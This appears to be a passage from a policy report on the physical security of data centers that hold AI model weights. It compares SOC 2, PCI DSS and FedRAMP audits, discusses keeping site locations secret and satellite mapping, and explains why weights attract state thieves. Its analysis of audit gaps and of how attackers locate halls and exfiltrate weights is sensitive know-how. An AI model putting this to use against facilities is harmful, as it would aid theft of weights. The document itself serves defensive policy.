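An audit may also leave out physical security when the operator rents its building and relies on the landlord for it. The operator's auditor can examine the landlord's controls, but operators more often use the carve-out method, which excludes those controls and leaves them to the landlord's own report, if it has one. According to its 2018 SOC 2 report, the colocation provider ColoHouse relied on Digital Realty for physical security.

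The SOC 2 report of CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, carves out its subcontractors. It does not disclose their actual controls, and the auditor did not evaluate them. A company can therefore receive a clean SOC 2 report without its auditor checking the physical security of the building that holds its servers.

A developer that rents a cloud company's machines in a colocation building may need two reports, one on the cloud company and one on the landlord. Digital Realty, a colocation landlord, restricts its report to customers, prospective customers and certain other parties, such as business partners exposed to risks from its service. A developer without a contract with the landlord may have to ask the cloud company for help getting the landlord's report.

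Some responsibilities fall to tenants. In its opinion on Telehouse, BDO assumed that tenants authorize their own visitors and send Telehouse a list of them, but did not check whether they do. Digital Realty's yearly review covers its own employees and contractors, not its tenants' staff, so its auditor may never notice when a tenant's access list is out of date.

### Working as designed and resisting an attack

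Schellman's tests address whether a badge reader works as designed, which means that it admits people with permission, keeps others out and logs the result. To resist an attack, the door also has to hold against someone with tools or a stolen badge long enough for guards to arrive. None of the physical security tests in Schellman's report involved trying to break in, measuring how long a wall or door would hold, or timing the guards.

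At each site, the auditors watched security staff monitor the badge system and inspected records showing that staff had acknowledged unusual events. They also checked a sample of closed incident tickets. This is useful evidence that guards deal with ordinary alarms, but the sample could not include an intrusion that nobody noticed, because it would have no ticket.

Schellman acknowledges that people can make mistakes or circumvent controls, and that its tests provide reasonable but not absolute assurance. A skilled intruder would try to circumvent those controls.

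Readers also need to separate the audited part of a report from material the operator added. Digital Realty's report ends with a table that matches its controls to NIST's security catalog, but Schellman did not examine it. For a NIST item on intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, Digital Realty lists only a control about cameras. A customer who skimmed the table might think an auditor had verified the alarms.

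SOC 2 audits could cover tougher tests, because operators write their own controls. An operator could commit to having outside specialists attempt a break-in every year without warning local staff, and set a maximum time for guards to reach the hall. The auditor would then check whether the tests took place and the guards met the limit. Microsoft lists "datacenter security verification" and "datacenter incident response" among Azure's audited controls, but it is unclear from these titles whether anyone simulates an attack. Equinix's unannounced intrusion tests suggest that such tests are practical.

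### The case for these audits

A strong argument for these audits is that they verify consistency across many sites, which no customer could do alone. If 1,000 tenants each spent one day a year at each of Digital Realty's 18 German sites, they would make 18,000 visits, or about 49 a day. Giving that many inspectors access to the buildings would itself weaken security. One accounting firm can do the work once for everyone, and it can see personnel records that an operator would never show to a thousand customers.

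Consistency also matters for security. An intruder may not need special skills if a former worker's badge still opens the door or nobody has reviewed the access list for years. Regular audits give operators a reason to fix such problems. The preparation at the University of Southern California shows that an audit can prompt improvements before the auditors arrive.

This defense is convincing for ordinary business data, where carelessness is probably a bigger danger than a trained team willing to spend months on one building. It is weaker for model weights, which could attract such a team. A developer should still insist on a recent Type 2 report that covers the exact building, since an operator that can't show that it cancels old badges is unlikely to stop a spy. The developer would also need a separate test of how well that building withstands an attack.

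## What PCI DSS and FedRAMP require of a building

An operator that deletes its camera recordings after 30 days can pass a SOC 2 examination, because the operator sets its own retention period and the auditor checks whether the operator follows it. By contrast, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires an operator to keep at least three months of camera recordings or door records for the entrance to a room that stores card data.

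FedRAMP, the US government's program for assessing the cloud services its agencies use, also requires specific building safeguards. Since 2026, however, it has let providers choose most of the figures, such as how often to review an access list.

### Requirement 9 of PCI DSS

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) published the current version of its card standard, PCI DSS 4.0.1, in June 2024 and took comments on it in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. Requirement 9 covers physical access to card data. ManageEngine's *PCI DSS Requirement 9* and WithPCI's *Requirement 9* list its five parts. The last column of the table shows how a shop and its cloud provider usually divide the work when the shop keeps its card data with the provider.

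| Part | What it covers | Who usually meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Procedures that staff understand | Both, each for its own sites |
| 9.2 | Entry controls, cameras and access logs | The provider at its data centers, the shop on its own premises |
| 9.3 | Staff access and visitors | The provider at its data centers, the shop on its own premises |
| 9.4 | Drives, backups and paper that hold card data | The provider for its disks, the shop for its own backups and paper |
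| 9.5 | Card terminals | The shop |

The strictest entry rules apply to "sensitive areas", which PCI SSC says include data centers, server rooms and any other area that concentrates card data. A company must monitor the entrances and exits of these areas with cameras, an access control system such as badge readers, or both. It must protect this equipment from tampering, compare the monitoring data with other records, and keep the data for at least three months unless the law restricts this, according to WithPCI's *9.2.1.1 Individual physical access to sensitive areas within the CDE is monitored*. Assessors observe the entrances, examine the equipment and interview staff, according to a copy of the testing procedures on SECURITM.

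Microsoft's 90 days of camera recordings roughly match PCI DSS's three-month rule. In its contract, Google mentions keeping recordings for only up to 30 days, so it would need its door records to meet the rule. Door records don't show anyone who follows a colleague in, so a company that relies on them can comply with PCI DSS and still have no record of an intruder. Three months may also be too short for model weights, since a theft can go unnoticed for longer, as Linwei Ding's did at Google.

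Part 9.3 allows people into sensitive areas only if their job requires it, and the company must revoke their access immediately when they leave the job. As written, this is stricter than Digital Realty's SOC 2 control, which gives the landlord one business day after notice to revoke access. Visitors need permission before they enter, an escort at all times, and a badge that expires and sets them apart from staff. The company must keep a log of their visits for at least three months.

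Under part 9.4, the company must keep drives, backups and paper records secure. When any of them leaves the site, a manager must approve the move, and staff must log it and use a delivery method they can track. The company must count its electronic media at least once a year, and destroy the media or make the data unrecoverable when it no longer needs them.

Part 9.5 deals with criminals who swap a shop's card terminal for a doctored one or attach a device that copies cards. The shop must keep a list of its terminals, inspect them for tampering and train its staff to spot it. It sets the frequency of inspections based on its own risk analysis. Regular inspections would also make sense for servers that hold model weights, since an intruder could add hardware to one and leave it running. PCI DSS applies this rule only to terminals, so the rule gives an assessor no reason to look for altered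 servers.

A cloud provider undergoes its own PCI DSS assessment and gives customers a document showing which requirements it meets and which they must meet themselves. Customers can then rely on the provider's assessment for the data center, but they must track which requirements the provider meets and check each year that it still complies. As with SOC 2, the assessment has a limited scope, which may leave out an AI developer's hall if nobody processes payments there.

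### Low, Moderate and High

FedRAMP, which dates from 2011, takes its requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. The catalog's PE family covers physical and environmental protection. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) selects a minimum set of controls for each of three levels. A system is Low if a security failure would do limited harm, Moderate if the harm would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic.

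FedRAMP used the same three names until 2026, when it replaced them with certification classes, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. Classes B, C and D closely follow Low, Moderate and High. Class A is a lighter entry level.

The PE family contains 51 controls and enhancements (additions to a control). FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* lists the classes that require each one. Class B requires 10, Class C 19 and Class D 26. A Class B provider must keep a list of people who may enter, check them at the door, log entries, monitor access, and control what equipment enters and leaves. It also needs basic protection against fire, heat and water. Class C adds intrusion alarms, surveillance equipment, and protection for data lines and power cables.

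Most of these controls contain blanks. PE-2, for example, requires the provider to review its list of authorized people at a set frequency but doesn't specify the frequency. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks, but in 2026 it removed most of its values, and none remain for the PE family. FedRAMP wants providers to compete on quality instead of adopting the maximum it allowed.

An outdated permission that nobody notices before the next review lasts for half the review interval on average, which is about six weeks with quarterly reviews and six months with yearly ones. A provider could meet PE-2 with either schedule. The agency can see the interval in the provider's record of its security decisions and refuse to use the service, but it has to know what interval to expect.

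### What High adds for a building

NIST and FedRAMP each add seven PE items at the top level, and six of them are the same.

| Item | What the provider must do | Does NIST add it at High? | Does FedRAMP add it at Class D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3(1) | Control access to the system itself, as well as the building | Yes | Yes |
| PE-6(4) | Monitor access to the system itself, as well as the building | Yes | Yes |
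| PE-8(1) | Maintain and review visitor records automatically | Yes | Yes |
| PE-11(1) | Have alternate power for a long outage | Yes | Yes |
| PE-13(2) | Suppress fires automatically and alert people | Yes | No, Class C already requires it |
| PE-14(2) | Raise an alarm if temperature or similar conditions become harmful | No, it is in no baseline | Yes |
| PE-15(1) | Detect water near the system automatically | Yes | Yes |
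| PE-18 | Place machines to limit damage and unauthorized access | Yes | Yes |

Only four of the seven Class D additions concern intruders, and the other three concern power, temperature and water. PE-3(1) and PE-6(4) are the most useful for protecting weights because they apply to the machines as well as the building. A provider could meet them with a locked cage that has its own reader and alarm. Neither requires the cage to resist an intruder for a set time or guards to arrive within one, so a provider could meet both in the example building, where an alarm at the rack comes too late.

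The remaining 25 items are in no FedRAMP class. They include round-the-clock guards, physical barriers, access control vestibules, lockable casings, tamper protection and checks for equipment leaving the site. No class requires protection against information leaking through electromagnetic signals. Class C's surveillance equipment will usually include cameras, but the item that would require providers to review recordings and keep them for a set time is also among the 25.

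The hyperscalers already do much of this. Google's circle locks are vestibules, and Microsoft locks its racks and screens people for metal as they leave. Their buildings are therefore probably more secure than a Class D certification requires, and a developer that asks only for the certification could get a much less secure building from another provider.

FedRAMP also does little to fill the biggest gap in SOC 2 audits, which is that they don't require anyone to try to break in. NIST's High baseline requires penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find weaknesses. But NIST lists attempts to get into the building as a separate enhancement, CA-8(3), and doesn't include it in any baseline. The High baseline is stronger on disposing of drives, since it requires staff to review, approve, track, document and verify the erasure or destruction of storage media, and to test the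 equipment they use for it.

### Assessors and inherited controls

An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes tests the provider's controls. For Classes B to D, the assessor must have finished the first assessment within the three months before the application, according to FedRAMP (2026). If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor can review what has changed since then instead of repeating it. Further assessments follow every year. Between them, providers must submit quarterly reports, and the deadline for reporting some security incidents is now as short as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

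For Class A, a provider can use a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months instead. The SOC 2 audit may then be the most rigorous test the provider's physical security has passed.

Most companies that sell online services to the government do not run data centers. A company that sells a document search tool running on AWS, for example, inherits AWS's physical controls, so its assessor relies on AWS's certification for the building and tests the company's own software and accounts. WhiteFiber's *FedRAMP Cloud* recommends asking the infrastructure provider early for the document that shows who is responsible for each control. The provider is typically responsible for physical and environmental controls.

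Inheritance saves a great deal of repeated work, but hundreds of certified services can then depend on one assessment of the same buildings. If an assessor misses a weak door, the mistake affects the certification of every service housed behind it.

A colocation landlord can also be part of this chain. *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (Thatcher and Aslam, 2025) says that Equinix's US data centers meet the High standard for physical and environmental security under FISMA, the federal information security law. This is Equinix's own statement, and it covers only the building.

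### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

In 2025 FedRAMP launched a new route to certification called 20x. Under the older route, now called Rev5, providers work through the NIST catalog control by control. Under 20x, providers show that they meet a shorter list of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and verify them continuously with software where they can. Class C providers need at least two automated checks for each indicator, and Class D providers need four.

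This method suits cloud software. A program can check every few minutes whether a company's data is encrypted, but it can't easily check whether a guard is paying attention or an escort stayed with a visitor.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links its indicators to related controls in the NIST catalog, but none to a PE control. The indicators in the first 20x pilot did not mention physical access either, according to FedRAMP (2025). The omission matters less because 20x has so far covered only services that run on clouds with a Rev5 certification. An assessor has already checked the physical controls of those clouds, and the new services inherit them.

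The arrangement can't last, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. Existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028. Before then, FedRAMP needs 20x rules for "self-hosted" services, whose providers are responsible for the physical machines. These include services whose providers put their own machines in a colocation building.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed to write these rules in 2027. FedRAMP would compare providers' existing commercial certifications with the Rev5 requirements and reuse those certifications where possible. The RFC did not name the certifications, but SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are obvious candidates.

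This could strengthen or weaken physical security, depending on which certifications FedRAMP accepts. FedRAMP noted in the proposal that many assessors have experience with commercial audits of physical infrastructure that go well beyond the NIST catalog. Its rules for buildings could become tougher if it adopted the best of those audits, but if it accepted an ordinary SOC 2 report, an agency would be relying on controls that the operator wrote for itself.

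The schedule is already slipping. FedRAMP certified the first full Class C service under 20x only in early November 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026). The Class D pilot has moved to January 2027, and this phase will last until at least June, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026). If the self-hosted rules are not ready when Rev5 closes, a new provider with its own data centers could temporarily have no route to certification. That could affect an AI developer that builds its own campus and wants to sell directly to the government.

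### Impact Levels 5 and 6 and classified regions

The US Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's and sorts cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including information in unclassified national security systems. The department has required providers to keep Level 5 machines physically separate from those that serve customers outside the federal government. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and the provider's staff need security clearances to work with it.

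NIST's baselines do not automatically apply to national security systems. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), guides agencies in choosing controls for those systems. It builds on the same NIST catalog, which contains several controls that fit classified work but are left out of FedRAMP. One allows only people with suitable clearances or authorization to enter without an escort. Another requires the owner to label hardware with the classification of the information it may hold. A third applies the national rules on signals that equipment emits unintentionally.

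The hyperscalers have built separate cloud regions for this work. AWS opened a region for Top Secret data in 2014, under a CIA contract that news outlets put at $600 million, and announced one for Secret data in 2017. Both are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet. Microsoft has Azure Government regions for Secret and Top Secret data. When it opened the Top Secret service to customers in 2021, Microsoft said the facilities met ICD 705, the US intelligence community's construction rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. Google instead offers an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run on machines in the customer's own building.

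These regions are good evidence that hyperscalers can go well beyond their usual commercial practice when a customer pays for it and sets the rules. They can operate a cloud disconnected from the internet, staff it with cleared people and build to a government construction standard. In 2024 Microsoft said it had also put an advanced AI model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies.

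It is less clear that the same methods would work for a frontier training cluster. The operators don't publish the size of their classified regions, but an intelligence agency's cloud in 2014 was surely much smaller than a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. A larger campus needs far more technicians and construction workers, and clearing each of them takes time. A developer's researchers also need constant access to the model they are training, which is hard to provide from an air-gapped building. It would be much easier to start by storing a finished model or running it for a few customers.

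### The four schemes side by side

The table compares the schemes a developer is likely to encounter when choosing a data center. The FedRAMP row describes Rev5 because 20x does not yet have its own physical security rules.

| Scheme | What it protects | Who checks | How often | How specific the physical rules are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The service and data that the operator describes | An accounting firm | Usually yearly, and twice a year at AWS | General goals, for which the operator writes its own controls |
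| ISO 27001 | Information within the certificate's scope | A certification body | A full audit every three years, with smaller ones in between | 14 physical controls to consider, without set figures |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | A qualified assessor, though smaller companies may assess themselves | Yearly | Detailed rules, some with figures, such as three months of entry records |
| FedRAMP Rev5 | Federal agencies' data in cloud services | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP and the agency | Yearly, with quarterly reports from the provider | 10 to 26 required PE items in Classes B to D, with figures that the provider sets |

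## Keeping data center locations secret

Some operators try to stop attackers from finding their buildings. AWS treats its data center addresses as confidential, while Google publishes a list of the towns and counties where it builds. Operators can no longer realistically hide a large AI campus, but they may still be able to hide what is inside.

### How operators hide a site

In 2012 AWS's chief information security officer, Stephen Schmidt, told a conference in Sydney that the company deliberately built nondescript data centers. It also kept their addresses off its intranet, so most employees didn't know where they were. Schmidt had to ask a vice president for permission to visit one, according to The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012).

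AWS still calls its data center locations "strictly confidential" and discloses them only to employees and contractors with an approved need to be on site. It won't give customers an address even for a disaster recovery plan, and instead refers them to its SOC 2 report and list of controls. It also refuses customer tours, because they would bring outsiders close to many other customers' machines. A developer that keeps its model weights in two AWS buildings therefore can't check for itself how far apart the buildings are.

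For a new site, secrecy often begins before anyone buys the land. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes three men who offered a Kentucky farmer $10 million for 250 acres. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name the company or himself. He presented a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that would have stopped the farmer from discussing the project, but the farmer refused to sign. Five months later, local officials said that a developer was considering the county for a data center.

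NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide who is behind a project. Many projects also have code names. Saint Charles, Missouri, considered "Project Cumulus" while the public did not know which large technology company was behind it, and officials in Pima County, Arizona, negotiated over "Project Blue."

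Much of this secrecy has a commercial purpose. Anonymity can help a developer get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). A communications consultant quoted in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) said developers also want to protect their financing terms, engineering plans and possible tenants' names. Security is sometimes a reason too. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* lists "early security considerations" among the company's reasons for having used NDAs.

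### Google's public list

Google's *Discover where the internet lives* lists more than 50 places in Asia, Europe and North America, nearly half of them still in development. It gives a town, county or region for each, but no street addresses. Like AWS, Google doesn't offer public tours.

Google is less open than the list suggests, because a site appears there only after the company is ready to announce it. Hermantown, Minnesota, is on the list, but an NDA kept city officials quiet about the 1.8-million-square-foot project there, and details came out only after a records request, according to the Minnesota House. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reports that Google's agreement with the water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, which is also on the list, was released with many pages blacked out.

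Google and AWS both protect many customers' data, and there is no public evidence that Google's sites suffer more intrusions because people know which towns they are in. This weakly suggests that a hyperscaler can protect its data centers without keeping their towns secret, but operators don't publish figures on intrusions.

### How locations become known

A data center needs land, power, water, permits and builders, and each of them leaves a trail.

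| Source | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Air quality permits | The number and size of backup generators, and sometimes the address, owner and blueprints |
| Power company records | A large new customer, such as one that wanted 2.2 gigawatts near the Kentucky farm by 2031 |
| Tax agreements | The company receiving the tax break and the site it covers |
| Public records requests | Officials' correspondence, such as a Pima County memo that linked Project Blue to AWS |
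| Local hearings | The proposed use of the land, and sometimes the company's name |
| Satellite images | Cleared land, new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations |

Officials can slow this process. An environmental group that Kainz interviewed said that environmental review documents in Minnesota often avoided the words "data center." Boondoggle's *REVEALED* reported that a citizens' group in Maryland had to go to court before Frederick County released extensive records of its communications with Amazon. But even if the documents reveal nothing, a job advert for data center technicians in a small town is a strong hint, and construction workers talk about what they are building. The consultant whom Saxena quoted called these projects the "worst kept secret ever."

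### The leaks of AWS's sites

In October 2018 WikiLeaks released *Amazon Atlas*, which included a map and a confidential Amazon document from late 2015 listing the addresses and some operational details of more than 100 data centers in 15 cities and nine countries. Data Center Dynamics counted 38 facilities in Northern Virginia, and AWS declined to comment. One site in Manassas, Virginia, operated as "Vandalay Industries," a reference to a fictitious company in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld*.

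The document is 11 years old and predates today's AI campuses, but it shows the main weakness of secret addresses. One leak can expose a hundred sites, and the operator can't move them.

A later leak showed that smaller sites had stayed fairly well hidden. *Amazon's hidden data centres* (SourceMaterial, 2025) reported that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023, whereas industry estimates had ranged from 100 to 475. In Germany, one public directory listed four Amazon data centers, but the leaked records contained 50. The undercount probably came from leased space, since Amazon had arrangements with 180 partners. A few racks in someone else's building don't require a new substation or a planning hearing, so they are much easier to hide than a campus.

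### Epoch AI's map of AI data centers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, maps large AI data centers using mostly public sources. Its *Methodology* describes three stages: finding a site, researching it, and estimating its power and computing capacity.

Researchers find leads on data center locations in news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. If they know only the county, they may search satellite images for cleared land and large buildings. AI data centers look different from warehouses because they usually have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Epoch AI found one Amazon site in Mississippi this way and confirmed it by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. An operator that uses the same design in several states makes its buildings easier to identify,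 even if they are nondescript.

Researchers then estimate how much power the computers use. They multiply the number of cooling units by the estimated capacity of each one, and divide by a factor for heat that comes from other equipment:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was within 1 percent. But an early estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because researchers had misidentified the type of cooling. The method doesn't yet work on AWS's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

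Epoch AI estimates how many chips a site holds from its power and the likely type of chip. An attacker could use these estimates to pick the most valuable targets without going near them. Removing Epoch AI's map wouldn't prevent this, because a capable state has its own satellites, and companies can already buy a similar analysis from SemiAnalysis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

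Epoch AI says its project began with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States. As of December 3, 2026, the project covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Operators have not necessarily hidden the rest, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. It says it may also miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

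### The 2021 plot against an AWS data center

In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texas man, planned to blow up an AWS data center, hoping to "kill off about 70% of the internet." He sent a confidential source a list of potential targets and later showed the source a hand-drawn map of the one he had chosen, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. The target was in Ashburn, Virginia, according to CTV News' *Texas man pleads guilty to planned Amazon data centre attack*.

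The source introduced Pendley to an undercover FBI employee, who gave him fake explosives in April 2021. Agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car. He pleaded guilty in June and received a 10-year prison sentence.

AWS's secrecy did not stop Pendley, an amateur working largely alone, from finding his target. The Justice Department doesn't explain how he found it, but Ashburn has so many data centers that he may not have needed the leaked list. An informant and the FBI stopped him. Iran's drone strikes on AWS sites in 2026 suggest that a state can find them too.

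Both cases involved destruction. A bomber may only need to know where the building is, but someone stealing model weights also has to find the right machine.

### The case against obscurity, and the reply

Cryptographers generally follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key stops working once its owner replaces it, but replacing a whole design is slow and expensive. A data center's address is even harder to replace, so its fences, doors and guards should hold against an intruder who has the address and the floor plan.

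An older opinion piece in Data Center Dynamics applies this argument to AWS. It calls the company's reason for withholding addresses "entirely bogus," because a determined attacker can find them while honest customers have to guess. One customer, for example, needed a street address to license software from SAP.

The usual reply is that nobody proposes secrecy as the only defense. Searching takes time and money, and it creates chances to get caught. Suppose a campus has 32 data halls, only one of which holds a model's weights, and a thief runs a 10 percent risk of detection in each hall. A thief who knows the right hall succeeds 90 percent of the time. A thief who has to try the halls in random order succeeds with probability

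P(success) = (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³²) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.27

Secrecy cut the thief's chance of success from 90 percent to 27 percent, but only because each hall had a working alarm or an alert guard. If there were no risk of detection, the thief would eventually find the right hall, and secrecy would only have delayed the thief.

Both sides are therefore partly right. An operator should design its defenses as if attackers already knew the location, and can then treat secrecy as extra protection. It should not accept a weaker door or fewer guards because the location is supposedly secret.

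### The campus, the layout and the machines

Operators could be trying to hide where the campus is, how its buildings are laid out, or which machines hold a particular model's weights.

| Secret | Who has to know | How it gets out | Can a gigawatt campus keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the campus | Neighbors, officials, utilities and builders | Satellite images, permits and hearings | No |
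| Layout of the buildings | Architects, builders, permit officials and staff | Permit files, contractors and former staff | Partly |
| Halls or machines that hold the weights | The developer and some of the operator's staff | Insiders and internal records | Probably, but the benefit may be small |

A gigawatt campus is too large to hide. One proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres (more than 60 square miles) and have its own gas pipeline, according to the Modern War Institute. Companies also often announce their largest projects. AWS's chief executive told CNBC that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 chips in Indiana (Data Centre Magazine, 2025). Epoch AI notes that many other arrangements between AI developers and cloud companies remain secret, but an attacker seeking Anthropic's models could start with the Indiana site.

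A data center's layout is easier to protect than its location. Satellite images show the roof and the cooling equipment but not the guard posts or the route to a data hall. Builders and permit officials, however, see the plans. Microsoft says it may have to give local governments detailed specifications of its design and security controls, and it tries to keep these specifications out of public records where the law allows. That should keep casual readers from finding them, though a foreign intelligence service could recruit a contractor. An operator can limit the damage by giving each contractor only the drawings for its own part of the job, and by changing patrols and camera positions after construction ends.

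The location of the weights within the campus comes closest to Kerckhoffs's idea of a key, because the operator can change it. An operator that suspects a leak can move a stored model to another hall, perhaps within hours. Few people need to know its current location, and a technician can replace a faulty part without knowing which model the machine runs.

This secret offers less protection when a model is in heavy use. A large training run may occupy most of a campus, and a popular model may run in many halls at once. In the 32-hall example, if half of the halls held a copy, the thief's chance of success would rise back to about 82 percent. Secrecy works better for a backup copy or for an unreleased model that runs on only a few machines.

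Small rented sites are easier to keep secret. The leaked German figures suggest that a cloud company can keep many of them out of public directories, so an outsider may struggle to learn that a cage in an ordinary city building holds a copy of a frontier model. A developer could reasonably ask its cloud company not to disclose such sites, but the landlord's staff would still see the equipment.

### What secrecy costs the public

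Residents have objected to NDAs because these agreements can delay public debate until officials have negotiated the deal. A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, told lawmakers that the public had four months' notice of a data center project, while the city and the developer had known about it for more than two years. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reported that NDAs had covered four of Wisconsin's seven major projects. Researchers in Virginia found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities they studied, according to Kainz.

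Some agreements also interfere with public records laws. AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that Pima County's NDA required the county to give the business 10 days' notice before releasing the name of Project Blue's final user, so that the business could ask a court to block the release. One county supervisor said he didn't learn that the NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it.

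Secrecy has also hurt the developers. Tucson's city council rejected Project Blue in 2025 after residents protested. The backers of Project Cumulus withdrew, and Saint Charles imposed a one-year ban on data center construction that August. In September, Pima County adopted a rule requiring it to disclose companies' names before any public body votes on their projects.

The largest operators began to abandon NDAs with local governments in 2026. Microsoft announced on March 18 that it would stop using them, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*, and it is working to end existing ones. Amazon made a similar announcement in early October, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Cooter's *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (2026) reported that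 by late October Google had followed and Meta was reviewing its practice. OpenAI joined them in the week of the November midterm elections.

These pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena points to an OpenAI project in Wisconsin that still depends on two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and a state agency. A company could therefore keep its pledge while the firms building its data center sign confidentiality agreements of their own.

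Legislation has moved more slowly. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against these NDAs by August 2026, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups opposed many of the bills. In October, New Jersey's Senate passed a bill to bar agreements that keep proposed data centers out of public review, as reported in *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). A similar bill in Pennsylvania cleared a Senate committee.

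Such laws should do little harm to security if they cover the company's name, the site, and its power and water use, because anyone with satellite images could work out much of that once construction starts. Disclosing floor plans, guard arrangements and camera positions could do more harm, but a law could exempt them and still let residents learn who wants to build next door.

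## Why model weights are a different asset to protect

A thief can gain far more from stealing model weights once than from stealing ordinary customer data, and the developer can do much less about it afterwards.

### What a thief gets

Customer data in a cloud data center belongs to thousands of organizations, so a thief who reaches one server usually gets only a small part of it. A trained model's value, by contrast, is in one set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which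 the weights may reveal.

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The models came from Meta and Mistral. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but if it can help someone build a weapon today, it will still be able to in five years.

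| | Typical customer data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the value lies | Across many customers' files | In one set of files |
| What one stolen copy gives the thief | Usually part of the data | The whole model |
| What the owner can do after a theft | Cancel cards, reset passwords, warn people | Very little |
| What servers decrypt during use | The records a task needs | The full set of weights, often on thousands of machines |
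| Most capable likely thief | Often a criminal group | A leading state's intelligence service |

Some customer data shares one or two of these features. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, for example, and states steal ordinary data too.

Good evidence shows that foreign companies want American models' abilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They used distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. It requires no break-in and produces an imitation instead of a copy of the weights. Good imitations could make theft less tempting, but the original weights would give a thief all of the model's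 abilities at once.

Weights are at least easier to guard than ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the techniques developers use to build better models. A researcher can give away a technique in a short conversation, which no door or guard would prevent. A developer can keep weights on a limited number of secured servers, and their size also makes them easier to protect.

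### How large the files are

A parameter is one of the learned numbers in a model, and the size of the files follows from how many there are:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief might keep only 4 bits, or half a byte, of each parameter, because models compressed in this way still work fairly well. The thief would then have to move only 500 gigabytes.

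Either version fits on a single drive, and a 30-terabyte drive could hold 30 full copies. But nobody could memorize the weights, since a terabyte printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they are too large to memorize and harder than most secrets to send out unnoticed.

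| How the data moves | Speed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an output limit that RAND gives as an example | 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years |
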